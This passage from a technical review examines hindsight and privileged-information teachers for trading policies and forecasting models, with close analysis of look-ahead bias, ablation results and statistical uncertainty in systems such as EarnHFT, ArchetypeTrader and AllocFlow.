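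The filter works because the value network learns only from the policy's own trades and those of Dual Thrust, a simple rule that uses only past prices, and never from the expert's trades. Neither the policy nor Dual Thrust uses later prices to choose its trades, so the average reward after an action is a fair estimate of what that action earns. The network's estimates also assume that later decisions are made without foresight. For the seller who could take 101 at once, the network would value waiting at 100, not at the hindsight value of 105.

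However, the filter is only as accurate as the value network. If each price move is a fair coin toss and trading is free, all actions have the same expected value, so the network's errors determine which labels pass. If those errors are equally likely in either direction, about half of the expert's labels pass.

The filter also evaluates one action at a time, which can make it too strict. Zeng and colleagues examined trades that their policies had declined but that a calculation based on the current signal recommended. When a policy made just one such trade and then returned to its old behaviour, trades accounting for 99.3% of the estimated missed profit turned out worse than doing nothing. But when the policies followed the calculation's recommendations at every step, all 50 improved. A filter that assumes the current policy will continue could therefore reject trades that are profitable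 only if later decisions change too.

Liu and colleagues trained on data from January 2016 to May 2018 and tested on the following year. In an *ablation*, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, they compared four versions:

| Training | Return in the test year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 6.96% | 0.06 |
| With Dual Thrust trades as examples | 19.99% | 0.38 |
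| With filtered hindsight labels | 28.34% | 0.58 |
| With both | 38.26% | 0.84 |
| Dual Thrust rule itself | 43.40% | 1.11 |

Dual Thrust buys when the price rises above the day's opening price by a set fraction of its recent range, and sells short when the price falls below the opening price by a similar amount. The full system received these two thresholds as inputs but still earned less than Dual Thrust. It did much better on a second futures contract, based on smaller companies, where it earned 24.73% without retraining while Dual Thrust lost 35.59%.

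One year is too short to rank the rows reliably. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1 for one year. All five ratios lie within about one standard error of each other. Liu and colleagues report a single result for each version and no version without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

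### Selling shares with a teacher that knows the day's prices

The 2021 system of Fang and colleagues buys or sells a fixed number of shares within a day. Every half hour, the student decides how much of the order to trade next, and a fixed schedule spreads that amount evenly over those 30 minutes. Both student and teacher receive past market data and the time and number of shares left, but only the teacher receives later prices.

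The student's loss combines the usual reinforcement-learning terms with the log loss on the teacher's actions. Fang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.01 for the log loss from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. During testing, the student always takes its most probable action.

Fang and colleagues measured the *price advantage*, which for a sale is how far the average selling price exceeds the stock's average price that day, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Over 33,176 test orders, and averaged over six training runs with different random seeds, the advantage was 5.19 basis points for a student trained on rewards alone and 6.17 for one that also had the teacher. The difference is worth about $98 on a sale of $1 million. They ignored commissions, but this hardly affects the comparison because both students have to trade the same number of shares.

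The test covered only May and June 2019, and share prices tend to move together, so the orders provide far less evidence than 33,176 independent trials would. In their supplement, Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three six-month periods:

| Test period | Rewards only | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2019 | 6.34 ± 0.20 | 6.49 ± 0.27 |
| September 2019 to February 2020 | 5.28 ± 0.16 | 5.35 ± 0.73 |
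| March to August 2020 | 3.93 ± 0.57 | 5.69 ± 0.73 |

The teacher made a clear difference only in the last period. In the main experiment, the two students performed similarly on the training data but differently on the validation data. The teacher may therefore have helped mainly by reducing overfitting.

In the supplement, Fang and colleagues also tested exact hindsight labels, replacing the learned teacher's actions with the results of a search for the best sequence of trades for each order. With these labels, the student's price advantage was 5.54, better than the 5.19 without a teacher but worse than the 6.17 with the learned one. They suggest that the learned teacher's actions are easier to learn because the teacher shares some of the student's inputs. This fits the theory of the imitation gap, since exact labels can change with any detail of the later prices, while a trained network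 may respond more to the time and shares left, which the student also receives as inputs.

Imitating actions chosen with future prices is less risky in order execution than in ordinary trading. The order has to be completed by the end of the day whatever the policy does, so a bad choice loses only the difference between the price at one time of day and the price at another.

### Hindsight values as training targets

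EarnHFT, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides every second how much of a cryptocurrency to hold and can't go short. Its inputs are its current position and 54 indicators computed from the last 60 seconds of prices and the order book. A second policy chooses every minute which of several trained traders to use. Only the traders are trained with hindsight.

Each trader is a network that predicts the value of every possible position. Its loss is:

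error in predicting its own rewards + α × divergence from the hindsight values

The hindsight values come from the dynamic-programming table described earlier, and α shrinks during training. The divergence is Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/q(a)), where π and q are action probabilities computed from the network's values and the table's values, respectively. The usual conversion makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action's value, so ln q(a) is the table's value for the action minus a number that is the same for all actions. For a history with many possible futures, the π with the lowest average divergence is therefore proportional to e raised to the *average* hindsight value.

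So the divergence term should push the network towards the averaged-hindsight rule rather than a clone. Suppose the trader can hold one unit or nothing. In the earlier example, holding is worth 1 before a rise and −20 before a fall, for an average of −1.1, while holding nothing is worth 0. The divergence term alone gives holding a probability of 25%, and the policy correctly stays out.

If π and q were swapped in the formula, the best π would be the average of the q's. The q's give holding a probability of 73% before a rise and almost zero before a fall. Because falls are rare, the average is 66%, so the policy would hold and lose money. As in a clone, the average would barely reflect the size of the loss.

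EarnHFT has a second training aid. Besides the trader's own experience, the training data include trades by the hindsight expert, each with the reward that followed. These can mislead a network that learns from rewards, because the expert holds the coin only when the price is about to rise. Suppose half of the data comes from the expert and half from a trader that holds or stays out at random. The expert holds in 90% of cases and always gains 1. The random trader holds in 50% of cases and averages −1.1. The average reward for holding in the combined data is:

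(0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.1) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.25

Holding looks profitable even though it loses 1.1 on average. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem because their example trades came from Dual Thrust. EarnHFT's hindsight values can counteract it because they cover every action on each record, including the ones the expert rejected.

Qin and colleagues tested the two aids on ether (ETH) and a smaller coin, GALA. The table shows the total reward after training and the average number of one-second steps for which the trader held a position.

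| Training aids | ETH reward | ETH holding time | GALA reward | GALA holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −29.6 | 39.1 | −0.01 | 284 |
| Expert's trades only | −1.40 | 4.15 | 0.24 | 38.7 |
| Hindsight values only | 4.87 | 35.8 | 2.89 | 147 |
| Both | 12.32 | 81.3 | 4.43 | 448 |

The expert's trades alone removed most of the loss on ETH but produced almost no profit on either coin. The hindsight values helped more, and on GALA they cut the training needed from 30,720 steps to 4,608. But these rewards may not come from the final test. Qin and colleagues describe the ETH market in this experiment as rising, which fits their validation period but not the test period, when the price fell by about 30%.

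The final tests of the complete EarnHFT system lasted nine days for each of four currency pairs. It earned 0.72% and 0.99% on two bitcoin pairs, 4.52% on ETH and 19.41% on GALA, more than any of the six methods it was compared with. Its annual Sharpe ratios were 1.22, 1.34, 2.92 and 9.77, but after nine days the standard error of such a ratio is about 6, so all four are within two standard errors of zero. The highest ratio came from GALA, in a rising market where a simple rule based on the order book also earned 13.95%.

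Qin and colleagues call their system "a very radical trader" and attribute this to the two hindsight aids, which provide information about profit but not risk. This seems plausible because a trader with perfect foresight never has to hold a position through a large loss.

### Whether the hindsight term still allows the best policy

Qin and colleagues state that training with the hindsight values still converges to the optimal action values. Their proof studies an update that replaces the network's value for each action with:

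λ × (reward + best value of the next situation) + (1 − λ) × (average value of all actions + the action's advantage)

The *advantage* is an action's value minus the average value of all actions, calculated from the values supplied to the network. The proof shows that this update leaves the optimal values unchanged and that repeating it reduces any error. But the proof assumes that the supplied advantages are already optimal, while the table's values assume perfect foresight in later decisions.

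The seller's choice between 101 now and waiting, with its true value of 100 and hindsight value of 105, shows the consequence. After many updates with a fixed λ, the network's value for waiting exceeds its value for selling by:

λ × (100 − 101) + (1 − λ) × (105 − 101)

At λ = 0.5, this is 1.5, so the seller wrongly waits. The seller takes the 101 only if λ is above 0.8. So with a fixed weight on hindsight, the values converge, but they may be wrong.

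Decaying α can correct this, although the proof does not cover the decay. As α falls to zero, λ rises to 1, and the update becomes that of ordinary Q-learning. The early influence of hindsight then dies out under the usual conditions, which include a finite number of situations, each visited infinitely often. A real network trained for a limited time has no such guarantee. The remaining bias depends on how quickly α falls and how long training continues afterwards. The bias is also small to begin with for a trader who can reverse a position cheaply.

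The proof's assumption is exactly true under one reading, in which every second of the training record counts as a separate situation. The next price is then certain, and the table contains the optimal values. But converging to them would mean memorising the perfect trades for that record, which is of no use on new prices.

Later systems kept the method, including *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trades cryptocurrency futures with borrowed money, up to five times its own capital. *FineFT* uses the hindsight values to pre-train a group of networks, with a penalty for actions that would leave too little money in the account. The training data again include the expert's trades, but also those of three fixed policies, one that holds nothing, one that holds the largest long position and one that holds the largest short position. These policies ignore the future, so their rewards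 are fair samples and should dilute the bias from the expert's trades.

According to the same paper, *MacroHFT* (2024) also trains on hindsight values. Its ablation removes two other components (a memory and a module that adapts the policy to market conditions), so it does not measure how much hindsight contributes.

### One trade per window and ten patterns

ArchetypeTrader, the 2026 system of Zong and colleagues, uses the planner described earlier, which makes one change of position in each twelve-hour window. Training has three stages:

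1. A network compresses 30,000 of the planner's windows into ten patterns. An encoder reads the prices, actions and rewards of a whole window and assigns it to a pattern, and a decoder learns to reproduce the actions from the pattern and the market data.
2. A policy called the selector learns to choose a pattern at the start of each window. Its goal is the profit over the window minus a penalty for giving a low probability to the pattern that the encoder assigned.
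3. Another policy, the adapter, may change the chosen plan once per window. It learns from its profits and from the best change in hindsight.

The selector's penalty is again the log loss, with ten patterns in place of "long" and "short". Compression makes the labels simpler, but they still depend on future prices. For example, one pattern goes short near the start of the window and stays short. The encoder can assign it after seeing the price fall for twelve hours, while the selector must choose it before the fall. On its own, the penalty would teach the selector how often each pattern turned out to fit, not which one earns the most on average.

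The adapter's reward uses hindsight in a different way. If it makes a change, it receives:

(profit − profit of the original plan) + β × (profit − profit of the best possible change)

If the adapter makes no change, it receives 0. The second bracket can't be positive, and the profit of the best possible change doesn't depend on what the adapter does. The term therefore acts as a penalty for making a change, and the penalty is larger the further that change falls short of the best one. An adapter with no useful information would learn not to change the plan.

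The ablation supports this reading. On three of the four coins, using the adapter without the hindsight term gave worse results than using no adapter. On BNB, for example, the return was 39.24% for the full system, 21.56% without the adapter and −4.29% with an adapter that lacked the hindsight term.

The test ran from January to the start of September 2024, on ten-minute data. Zong and colleagues also retested EarnHFT and two simple trading rules:

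| Coin | ArchetypeTrader | EarnHFT | Better of the two simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (BTC) | 76.25% | 24.56% | −15.44% |
| Ether (ETH) | 41.93% | −0.92% | 27.45% |
| DOT | 147.48% | 16.95% | −40.59% |
| BNB | 39.24% | −0.40% | 88.32% |

EarnHFT was still profitable on two coins, but it was designed to trade every second, so ten-minute data may understate its performance. On BNB it hardly traded, and its annual volatility was 1.77%. Both simple rules beat ArchetypeTrader on that coin.

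The largest return, 147% on DOT, depended heavily on the number of patterns and the window length. Using 20 patterns instead of 10 reduced it to 29%, and using 5 reduced it to 39%. With 10 patterns, halving the window length gave 55% and doubling it gave 74%. All of these are profits, but such a sharp peak suggests that luck contributed to the best result. Averaging over neighbouring settings would give a more stable estimate, as would choosing the settings on validation data and testing them on several later periods.

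Zong and colleagues write that the decoder produces its actions from the "upcoming states" of the window. This is harmless if it reads each state only when that state arrives. But if someone reproducing the system gave the decoder the whole window at once in a backtest, the results would include look-ahead bias, even with the planner switched off.

### A teacher without hindsight

In *AllocFlow*, Wang and colleagues deliberately chose demonstrations that are "not hindsight-optimal portfolios". Their main teacher combines trading formulas found on earlier data. They used the demonstrations to give the policy sensible starting directions and position sizes, then trained it on rewards to improve returns.

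The policy first learns to imitate the teacher's portfolios. It then learns from the rewards of its own proposals, with a small penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself made after the imitation stage. This penalty resembles the imitation term in the other systems, but the policy can always match the frozen copy because both have the same inputs.

The first test covered the 14 months from November 2024 to the end of 2025. Every trade had a 0.05% fee, compared with 0.02% in most of the EarnHFT and ArchetypeTrader tests. Returns are annualized, and the largest loss is the biggest drop from a previous peak.

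| Policy | Return | Largest loss | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 33.92% | 19.57% | 1.47 |
| Clone | 27.79% | 29.10% | 0.95 |
| After training on rewards | 51.38% | 12.81% | 2.19 |

Over a further six months in 2026, the same policy had an annualized return of 62.53% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.06. This is the strongest evidence for any of these systems, though the record is still short. Five training runs gave similar results on the first test, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in the Sharpe ratio, but all five were tested in the same market over the same period. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio estimated from 14 months of returns is about 0.9, ten times the standard deviation across runs.

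The teacher doesn't have to be profitable. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three simpler teachers and compared Calmar ratios, the annual return divided by the largest loss. The clone of one trend-following rule lost money and had a ratio of −0.56, but training the clone on rewards raised the ratio to 1.86. With the main teacher, the ratio rose from 0.96 to 4.04. Without imitation, the policy lost 75% a year.

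*AlphaLedger* (2026) uses the past outcomes of whole trading formulas instead of single trades. Its student writes the formulas step by step. A frozen teacher receives each finished formula and its performance record, and the student learns to match the teacher's preferences at every step. All the outcomes were known before the training cut-off, and the deployed student receives none of them. A formula's record can combine the results of many trades, so luck should affect it less than it affects the label for a single trade.

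### The missing test of a plain clone

None of the four systems with hindsight teachers has a reported result for a plain clone, meaning a policy trained only on the expert's actions and tested on new prices. The closest result is in the supplement of Fang and colleagues, which used exact labels, but that student also learned from rewards. Qin and colleagues did not test cloning alone either, because they added the expert's trades to the data of a network that learns from rewards. Zong and colleagues never tested their system without the demonstrations, so even the overall contribution of the demonstrations is unknown.

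The experiments therefore don't measure how much a plain clone would lose in a real market. They also provide little evidence on whether a hindsight teacher is better than an ordinary one. In Liu and colleagues' ablation, hindsight labels added 21 percentage points to the return, and Dual Thrust trades added 13. But the labels entered through the filtered loss and the trades through the training data, so the difference could come from the teacher, the method or both.

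*AllocFlow* is better designed to answer this question, because Wang and colleagues trained the same network on four teachers in turn and report results before and after training on rewards. None of the four teachers had hindsight. Adding a fifth that knew the next day's prices would show how much a policy cloned from it earns and whether that policy is a better starting point for training on rewards.

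## Future information as a training aid for forecasts

A model that forecasts the return over the next 20 days usually learns from histories, each paired with the return that followed. This training does not use the daily prices within those 20 days, although they are also on record. The deployed model will never receive these prices as inputs, but they might help it learn the same forecast from fewer examples.

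Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, set out the general method. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs of an input x and a label y. In their version, each training example is a triple (x, x*, y), where x* is extra information about the example, and the finished model receives only x. An earlier version of the work called x* "hidden" information, and they changed the word to "privileged". Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give three examples:

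| Input x | Extra information x* | Label y |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's condition before surgery | Complications and symptoms in the following two weeks | Outcome after three weeks |
| Image of a biopsy | Pathologist's written report on the image | Cancer or no cancer |
| Exchange rates up to now | Exchange rates after now | Whether the rate will go up or down |

A pathologist writes the report by looking at the image, so a good enough model could work out the report's contents from the image alone. Vapnik and Izmailov rely on this when they argue that no rule based on the extra training information x* (here, the report) can beat the best rule based on the ordinary input x (the image). The assumption doesn't hold for exchange rates because later rates reflect events that earlier rates don't, so a teacher can't pass on most of the accuracy it gains from later rates.

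### Estimating how difficult each example is

Vapnik and Vashist built their method on the support vector machine, which classifies an example by the sign of a score f(x). Training tries to give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The amount by which an example falls short is its *slack*:

slack = max(0, 1 − y × f(x))

Here y is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. If the score is 0.3, the slack is 0.7 when the price rises and 1.3 when it falls.

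When no boundary separates the rises from the falls, training has to find a slack for each of the n examples as well as the coefficients of f, so there are more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that this is why such problems need more data. The usual bound on the excess error shrinks like 1/√n for these problems, but like 1/n when a boundary can separate the rises from the falls. Reaching the same bound takes about 100,000 examples at the slow rate and about 320 at the fast one. A teacher who supplied the slacks of the best available rule would restore the fast rate.

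Because no teacher knows these slacks, the method, called SVM+, estimates them as a function of x* while it learns f from x. For example, later exchange rates might show that one rise was brief and another continued for a long time. Training can then allow an error on the brief rise while requiring a correct prediction for the long one. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that SVM+ is a special case of giving training examples different weights.

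Estimating the slacks from x* normally proceeds at the slow rate too, and Vapnik and Izmailov expect a faster rate only if the teacher chooses x* and a simple enough set of slack functions well. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learnining with Privileged Information*, likewise promise faster learning only under conditions on the extra information. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, add that the justification doesn't extend beyond support vector machines. Even when the conditions hold, the model only approaches the best rule based on x more quickly, and that rule is right half the time if the price moves like a fair coin toss.

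Tang, Tiňo and colleagues (2014) ran an early test on market data in *Support Vector Ordinal Regression using Privileged Information*. They predicted which of four ordered categories the daily price spread of the FTSE 100 index would fall into, using the previous five days as input and the next five as extra information. Over 36 test months, the error rate fell from 58.8% to 56.4% (p = 0.03). The same method reduced errors in predicting the intensity of a chaotic laser from 5.5% to 4.6%. The market gain is small, and SVM+ has four settings to tune instead of two, according to Gavrilov (2012) in *SVM+*.

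### Training on a teacher's probabilities

Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a method that works with any kind of model, called *generalised distillation*:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from x*.
2. Divide the teacher's scores by a number T, the *temperature*, and convert them to probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a student that receives only x, using the loss (1 − λ) × (loss on the real labels) + λ × (loss on the soft labels).

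A higher temperature makes the soft labels less certain. If the teacher's score for "up" is 4 higher than its score for "down", the probability of "up" is 98% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 4.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a probability carries more information than a label, so the student should need fewer examples. Their rate calculation assumes that the teacher learns at the fast rate and that the student learns from the teacher at a rate faster than 1/√n. They call the second assumption a general situation but don't prove it, and Provodin and colleagues consider it hard to satisfy.

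Four simulations with 50 inputs and 200 training examples show when the method can help. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| Extra information | Student alone | Student with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| The inputs without their measurement noise | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| The three inputs that matter, the same in every example | 89% | 97% | 98% |
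| The three inputs that matter, different in each example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

In both successful cases, x* is a fixed function of x, so the student can learn to compute it. A teacher with noise-free inputs was right 90% of the time but could hardly help, because the student cannot infer the noise from x. Future prices are closest to this case, because the price moves between now and the forecast date are noise that the student cannot remove.

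High temperatures can also distort the student's probabilities. Suppose the price rises after 90% of identical histories, and the teacher, which has the later prices, always scores the correct direction 4 points above the wrong one. A student trained only on soft labels learns a probability of a rise of 89% at T = 1 but 68% at T = 4. Both predict a rise, but a trader who weighs frequent small gains against rare large losses needs the right probability.

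### Using the prices in between

The clearest proof that later data can help concerns a series whose intermediate points are available only in training. Take a value X today, a value Z tomorrow and a value Y the day after:

Z = X + noise
Y = Z + noise

X and both noises are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X, so the correct coefficient is 1. There are two ways to estimate it from n past examples:

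- *Direct regression* fits Y to X. Both noises blur the relationship, so the variance of the estimated coefficient is about 2/n.
- *Chained regression* fits Z to X, fits Y to Z, and multiplies the two coefficients. The first has a variance of about 1/n. The second has a variance of about 1/(2n), because Z varies twice as much as X and so reveals the slope more precisely. The variance of their product is about 1.5/n.

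Chaining is therefore as good as having a third more examples. The finished model multiplies X by one number, and Z is used only during training, as an intermediate target. The advantage grows with the distance to the forecast date. Over ten such steps, the variance is 10/n for direct regression and about 2.9/n for chaining, where 2.9 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10.

The forecasts improve much less. With 100 examples, the average squared error over two steps is 2.02 for direct regression and 2.015 for chaining. Noise in the two future steps contributes 2 to both figures. This series is a random walk, so the correct forecast is that the price won't change, and there is no profit to find. The estimated coefficient is typically off from its true value of 1 by 0.14 with direct regression and by 0.12 with chaining. A trader could mistake either error for a real pattern, though the false signals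 from chaining are weaker.

The gain depends on the teacher's inputs. If a teacher is trained to predict Y from Z alone and a student is then trained to match its predictions from X, both with squared loss, the student's coefficient equals the chained one. If the teacher receives X as well as Z, it fits the training data better, but the student's coefficient is the same as in direct regression. This is because least squares makes the teacher's errors uncorrelated with X, so removing them from Y does not change the regression on X. The gain therefore comes from the assumption that X affects Y only through Z.

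Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* that chaining is on average never worse than direct regression, whatever the number of training examples. The proof assumes that the relationships are linear, that the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction, and that each point depends only on the one before. In the example, the two methods give the same answer if either noise term is zero.

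The assumptions matter more as the data grows. Suppose X also has a small direct effect, so that Y = Z + 0.1 × X + noise. The correct coefficient is now 1.1, but chaining converges to 1.05. Chaining is still better with fewer than about 160 examples because it has lower variance, but direct regression is better with more. A trader could easily create this problem by using tomorrow's price as the only intermediate target when today's trading volume also affects the price the day after.

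Karlsson and colleagues found the same trade-off when they forecast air pollution in five Chinese cities. With 200 training examples and a six-hour horizon, chaining raised R² (the share of variation explained) by 0.02 to 0.04 in four cities and left it unchanged in Beijing. In a test with a 24-hour horizon, chaining did worse than direct regression at every sample size, and adding more intermediate points did not help. They attribute this to small model errors that compound at each step. Chaining also improved predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progressed over 48 months, using examinations at 12, 24 and 36 months as intermediate points.

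When the assumptions are doubtful, they suggest training a linear student partly on real outcomes and partly on the chained model's predictions. Its coefficients are then a weighted average of the direct and chained ones. With a well-chosen weight, this is at least as good as either. In the pollution data, it did best at a horizon of 12 hours.

*Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (Jung and Johansson, 2022) extends the guarantee to series whose measurements are a nonlinear function of a hidden state, provided that the model recovers that state up to a linear transformation. It also shows that the gain from chaining vanishes when the model has more features than training examples. Such a model can fit the training data perfectly, so the chained regressions reproduce every Z and then every Y, and the intermediate step improves nothing.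 A very large network may therefore not get the same benefit.

Their neural networks improved when trained to predict the final outcome from every intermediate point as well as from the start. Networks trained only to predict each next point did poorly, apparently because they kept what was easy to predict and lost information about the outcome. Generalised distillation did not improve on ordinary training in these tests.

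### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A teacher that receives x as well as x* can still help if there are extra examples without labels. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*. Suppose Y = X + Z + noise, where Z is now independent of X and all variances are again 1. Regressing Y directly on X treats Z as noise, so the coefficient has a variance of 2/n. A teacher that receives both X and Z can separate their effects and then predict Y for the unlabelled examples. The variance of the student's coefficient is about 1.5/n with as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones, and about 1/n with an unlimited number.

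Unlabeled examples are common in online shopping, where most searches don't lead to a purchase, but rare in trading, where every past moment eventually gets a label. For a 20-day return, only the last few weeks of the record have some later prices but no final outcome.

Yang and colleagues also found that the most accurate teacher does not always produce the best student. They used Amazon data to train models to rank products by likelihood of purchase. The scores below measure ranking quality relative to a model trained without a teacher.

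| Teacher's extra information | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the results page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the customer clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the customer put it in the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The differences among the last three students are small, but Yang and colleagues found the same effect in a controlled experiment on public data. As they made an artificial feature more predictive of the label, the student first improved and then got worse. At the extreme, the feature is identical to the label, and the teacher repeats it, noise included. A forecasting teacher that receives the price on the forecast date does the same, because that price is the label.

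Each additional feature also gives the teacher another coefficient to estimate from the same labelled examples. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error and apply it to an example with ten hidden features of decreasing strength, ten ordinary inputs, 30 labelled examples and unlimited unlabelled ones. In this example, the student's squared error is lowest when the teacher receives the six strongest hidden features. It is then 39% lower than without a teacher, compared with 22% lower when the teacher receives all ten hidden features.

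Withholding the regular features x from the teacher is risky if the privileged features x* don't contain everything relevant. On three public ranking datasets, teachers given both x and x* improved the student's score by 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5%. Teachers given only x*, as in generalised distillation, changed it by +7.7%, −5.4% and −15.0%.

### Whether the extra information deserves the credit

Provodin and colleagues reran several of the experiments behind these methods and concluded that the gains often had other causes. In the simulation where the teacher knew the distance from the true boundary, they increased the number of training examples:

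| Training examples | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

Another experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues used sharp images of handwritten digits to train a student that received blurry ones. The student's advantage disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer than the original 50 passes through the data. In a third experiment, on predicting the forces in a robot arm, the student improved as the teacher's labels approached zero. Labels near zero contain no knowledge about the arm, so the teacher probably helped only by discouraging extreme predictions.

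They also tested TRAM, a network with two outputs, only one of which receives the extra information. Both outputs share internal features, which the network learns while it has the extra information. On a simulated task, replacing that information with zeros gave the same results, so the benefit came from the network's design.

Finally, they compared the methods on four real datasets. The first two rows of the table use a ranking score on which random guessing gets 0, and the others use accuracy.

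| Task | Without extra information | Generalised distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The shopping task most resembles price forecasting, because its extra information consists of clicks and other actions that come after the prediction. The teacher had a large advantage on this task, but none of it transferred to the student.

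These results do not refute the proof of Karlsson and colleagues, which concerns a different method and implies the largest benefit when examples are scarce. Provodin and colleagues say that they have not ruled out a benefit. But they wrongly calculate that a linear teacher with both kinds of input makes the student slightly worse when there are no unlabelled examples. The term they drop as negligible is as large as the difference they report, and the exact calculation shows no change in the student.

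They attribute the gains of Yang and colleagues mainly to the unlabelled data. But Yang and colleagues had tested, as a control, a teacher that labelled the same extra examples without privileged features. It improved the student by at most 1% on the public datasets and by 2.8% on Amazon's, well below the gains with privileged features. The unlabelled examples and the extra information seem to work only in combination.

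Market data may count as scarce even when the record is long. In the earlier example, a rough estimate of a share's small average gain required 40 years of daily returns, so lower variance would be valuable. But weak patterns also make it hard to check the assumptions that lower the variance. A fair test would compare the student with an equally well-tuned model trained for as long, and with a student whose teacher received a constant or random numbers instead of the later prices.

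More recent papers have not settled the dispute. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) still states that the fast learning rate holds "under certain conditions". *PG-SFT* (2026) lists several new findings that privileged teachers can bias a student or give unstable gains.

### Recent teachers that use later values

Newer forecasting systems differ mainly in how they keep the student from fitting parts of the future that its inputs can't predict. The teacher in *TS-Memory* (2026) searches the training data for past windows that resemble the current one and looks up what followed each. It weights these outcomes by similarity and summarises them as quantiles, which become the student's targets. If ten equally similar histories led to nine rises of 1 and one fall of 20, the median is +1 but the 5% quantile is −20, so the targets still reflect the rare fall. Every window and its outcome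 must lie within the training period. The paper notes that this safeguard doesn't cover the data originally used to train the underlying forecasting model.

*Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Calibrated Language Models* (2025) trains a student to reproduce the privileged teacher's predictions, internal features and attention maps, which record how strongly the network relates different parts of its input. If such features depend on future values, the student can learn only a typical version of them for each history, as with any other target.

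*Learning from the Future* (2026) trains a network to predict the next item a user will choose. The network acts as both teacher and student, but it sees the user's later choices only when acting as teacher. The paper calls the teacher's advantage "double-edged" because some of it comes from patterns that the student could find in the past and some from the future alone. The training method therefore withholds from the student the parts of the teacher's signal that differ too much from what the past supports.

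A trader would need to be careful with such a filter. In the example with the rare fall, a student that assigns 90% probability to a rise disagrees most with the teacher just before a fall. A filter that skipped whole examples with large disagreements would remove the falls from the teacher's signal and make the student more confident in the trade that loses money.

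## Policies trained by teachers that observe more

Robotics researchers often train a policy to copy a teacher that has more information, and the method has worked well in driving, walking and flying. The extra information is usually about conditions that already exist when the policy must act, such as the position of an obstacle or the friction of the ground, whereas a hindsight expert uses future prices, which are still undetermined at that point.

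A market can contain both hidden information that a student can infer from past prices and hidden information that it can't. Suppose each price move is up or down by 1 and repeats the previous direction with probability 0.6 on trending days and 0.4 on reversing days. One teacher observes the type of day but no future prices. It follows the last move on trending days, bets against it on reversing days, and earns 0.2 per move before fees. A student can learn to do nearly the same by counting how often moves repeat. Whether repeats or reversals are more common correctly identifies the type of day in 85% of cases after 25 observations and in 97% after 100. Another teacher observes the next price and earns 1 per move. Even a student that has correctly identified the type of day can match this teacher's action only 60% of the time, however many past moves it observes.

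A hidden fact must also last long enough to be useful. Swamy and colleagues, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point to earlier work on facts that change throughout an episode and leave a trace for only one step. A student can't refine its estimate of such a fact from history. If the market changed type at random before every move, past moves would not reveal the current type, even though it existed when the trader acted.

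### Learning by Cheating and DAgger

The best-known example of a teacher with extra information about the present is in *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The student had to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator using one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. The teacher received a map showing the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car, so it could learn to drive without also learning to interpret images. The student then learned from the teacher how to act on a given image.

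The teacher learned by behavioural cloning from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The teacher's training labels were the points the car passed through next, so they came from later in the record. This caused little trouble because the autopilot chose its route based on the situation at the time, which the map mostly showed.

The student first copied the teacher on the recorded drives. It then trained with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, a standard method of on-policy imitation:

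1. Let the student act and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of them.
3. Add these labels to the training set.
4. Retrain the student on the whole set and return to step 1.

A trained teacher can be queried as step 2 requires, unlike a recording of a human driver. Chen and colleagues could also query it for the action it would take in the same place under each possible command, such as turning left or going straight. The student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, and on a harder benchmark its success rate in dense traffic was 18 percentage points above the previous best.

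### Why on-policy labels can reveal a hidden fact

DAgger also solves a problem that arises when a student uses its own past actions as evidence. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this problem with a task in which one of five buttons is correct for the whole episode. Only the expert observes which one, but after each press the student gets feedback that is sometimes wrong.

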